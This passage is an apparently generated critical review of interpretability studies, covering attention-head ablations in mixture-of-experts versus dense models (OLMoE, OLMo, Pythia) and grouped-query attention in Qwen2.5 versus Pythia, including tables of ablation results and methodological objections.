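Xu suggests that experts need a stable way to bring information from earlier positions because sparse routing replaces the "everywhere-to-everywhere" connections of a dense model. But only attention connects positions, and expert routing doesn't apply to attention. A mixture of experts could still change which heads are useful, since it changes how information is processed after it arrives. However, Xu's account doesn't explain why previous-token heads in particular would become more useful.

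The hypothesis makes four predictions:

1. Other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX, will depend most on previous-token heads for the greater-than, successor and city tasks.
2. Within one such model, tasks that need attention from the final position to a single target will depend on other heads, while tasks that combine several positions will depend on previous-token heads.
3. Dense models trained on the same data won't show the pattern across tasks.
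4. The pattern will follow the architecture, appearing in a mixture-of-experts model trained on the Pile but not in a dense model trained on DCLM.

Xu would consider the hypothesis refuted if a mixture-of-experts model of similar size relied mainly on task-specific heads for several of these tasks. Mixtral and DBRX are poor candidates for that test because they use roughly 13 and 36 billion parameters per token. If they didn't show the pattern, the hypothesis could still hold for smaller models.

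Xu's exception for the name task is a bigger problem. Xu makes it because the answer depends on attention from the final position to one name. But the greater-than and city screens also test for attention from the final position to one item, a year or a city. If OLMoE had relied on task-specific heads for those tasks, the same exception could have covered them. To make the second prediction a real test, Xu would have to classify each new task before removing any heads.

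The fourth prediction is the most informative, because it separates the effect of data from the effect of architecture. Testing it properly would take dense and mixture-of-experts models trained on each of two datasets, with several seeds per combination, or 16 models with four seeds. The current evidence comes from one copy of one mixture-of-experts model, and Xu calls it a starting point.

### Clusters of heads that fail in OLMoE

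*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery* reports another contrast between dense and mixture-of-experts models. Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any position in each of 2,000 prompts, and clustered heads whose largest weights tended to be high on the same prompts. This avoided choosing an attention pattern in advance. Xu then zeroed one cluster per model and type of text, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of heads.

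In OLMoE, the clusters on ordinary text were almost unrelated to the standard attention patterns. Xu suspected routing was the reason, because heads might work together differently when different experts are active. Dividing the prompts into four groups by routing revealed clearer clusters in one group, and none of ten random divisions did as well. The OLMoE row below covers only that group.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change, random heads | Change in correct token's logit |
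|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, repeated tokens | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, repeated tokens | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, ordinary text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |

Xu concludes that the clusters pass the test in both dense models but fail in OLMoE, where removing the heads improved the model's predictions. The improvement was larger on prompts outside the routing group, where the loss fell by 1.25.

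The OLMoE result depends on whether the effect is measured by the correct token's logit or by the loss. The logit fell in OLMoE, as it did in the dense models, but Xu treats the fall as a sign of damage in the dense models and as an effect in the wrong direction in OLMoE. The loss is the better guide, because it depends on the correct token's probability, which depends only on differences between logits. The correct token became more likely in OLMoE, so the logits of competing tokens must have fallen further. But the same reasoning weakens the Pythia result on ordinary text, where the logit fell a lot but the loss barely changed. Accuracy did fall there, from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads had some effect.

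The comparison with random heads also favours the dense models. In the test on ordinary text, Xu seems to have drawn the random heads from the whole model, while the clusters came from the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia, where removing any heads tends to do more damage. OLMoE's cluster had less of this advantage because it was spread over eight layers, from the first to the last.

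Finally, Xu tested removing OLMoE's clusters only on ordinary text. On repeated tokens, the clusters matched the standard attention patterns about as well as the dense models' clusters did. Removing them there too would show whether the failure is general to OLMoE or specific to this way of grouping its heads on ordinary text.

### Heads that share keys and values

Architectures also differ in their attention heads. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share the same keys and values. Many newer families use it, but none of the panel models does, so it can't explain the differences between them.

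Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this design concentrates circuits in fewer heads. The study compares Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped queries. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. This table shows how many removals that took in models of similar size:

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
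|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeated tokens | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Factual recall | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |

The factual recall figures are for facts that every tested model in the family recalled correctly, and they are sensitive to that choice. For Pythia-6.9B, 93 removals were enough on those shared facts, but 4 were enough on all the facts that the model recalled correctly.

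The counts are hard to compare because one removal can disable more query heads in Qwen than in Pythia. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 query heads in each layer share two sets of keys and values. According to the paper's appendix, removing one set disables all six query heads that use it. The five highest-ranked heads on the name task are heads 6 to 10 in layer 0, which all use the same set. Six removals could therefore disable up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 that Venkatesh removed from Pythia-1.4B on the repeated-token task. A fairer comparison would remove equal numbers of query heads from both models, or remove whole groups of heads from Pythia too.

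The damage may also be general rather than specific to the task. In both of the larger Qwen models, the most important heads for the name task and for factual recall are in layer 0. The top five for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B are heads 0.1 to 0.5, which all share the same keys and values. Bair and colleagues found that removing one of these, head 0.3, severely damaged the model's performance in both mathematics and coding. Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer as a control, which did no harm, but this control can't show whether removing other heads in layer 0 would have done as much damage.

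The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. According to the text, its factual recall breaks after eight removals, but the results table lists one. Venkatesh describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which recall depends on a single bottleneck. But if the table is right, all three Qwen models break after one removal, and the evidence for a sudden change is mainly that the most important head moves from layer 4 to layer 0.

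Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of grouped queries would require training matched models with and without them.
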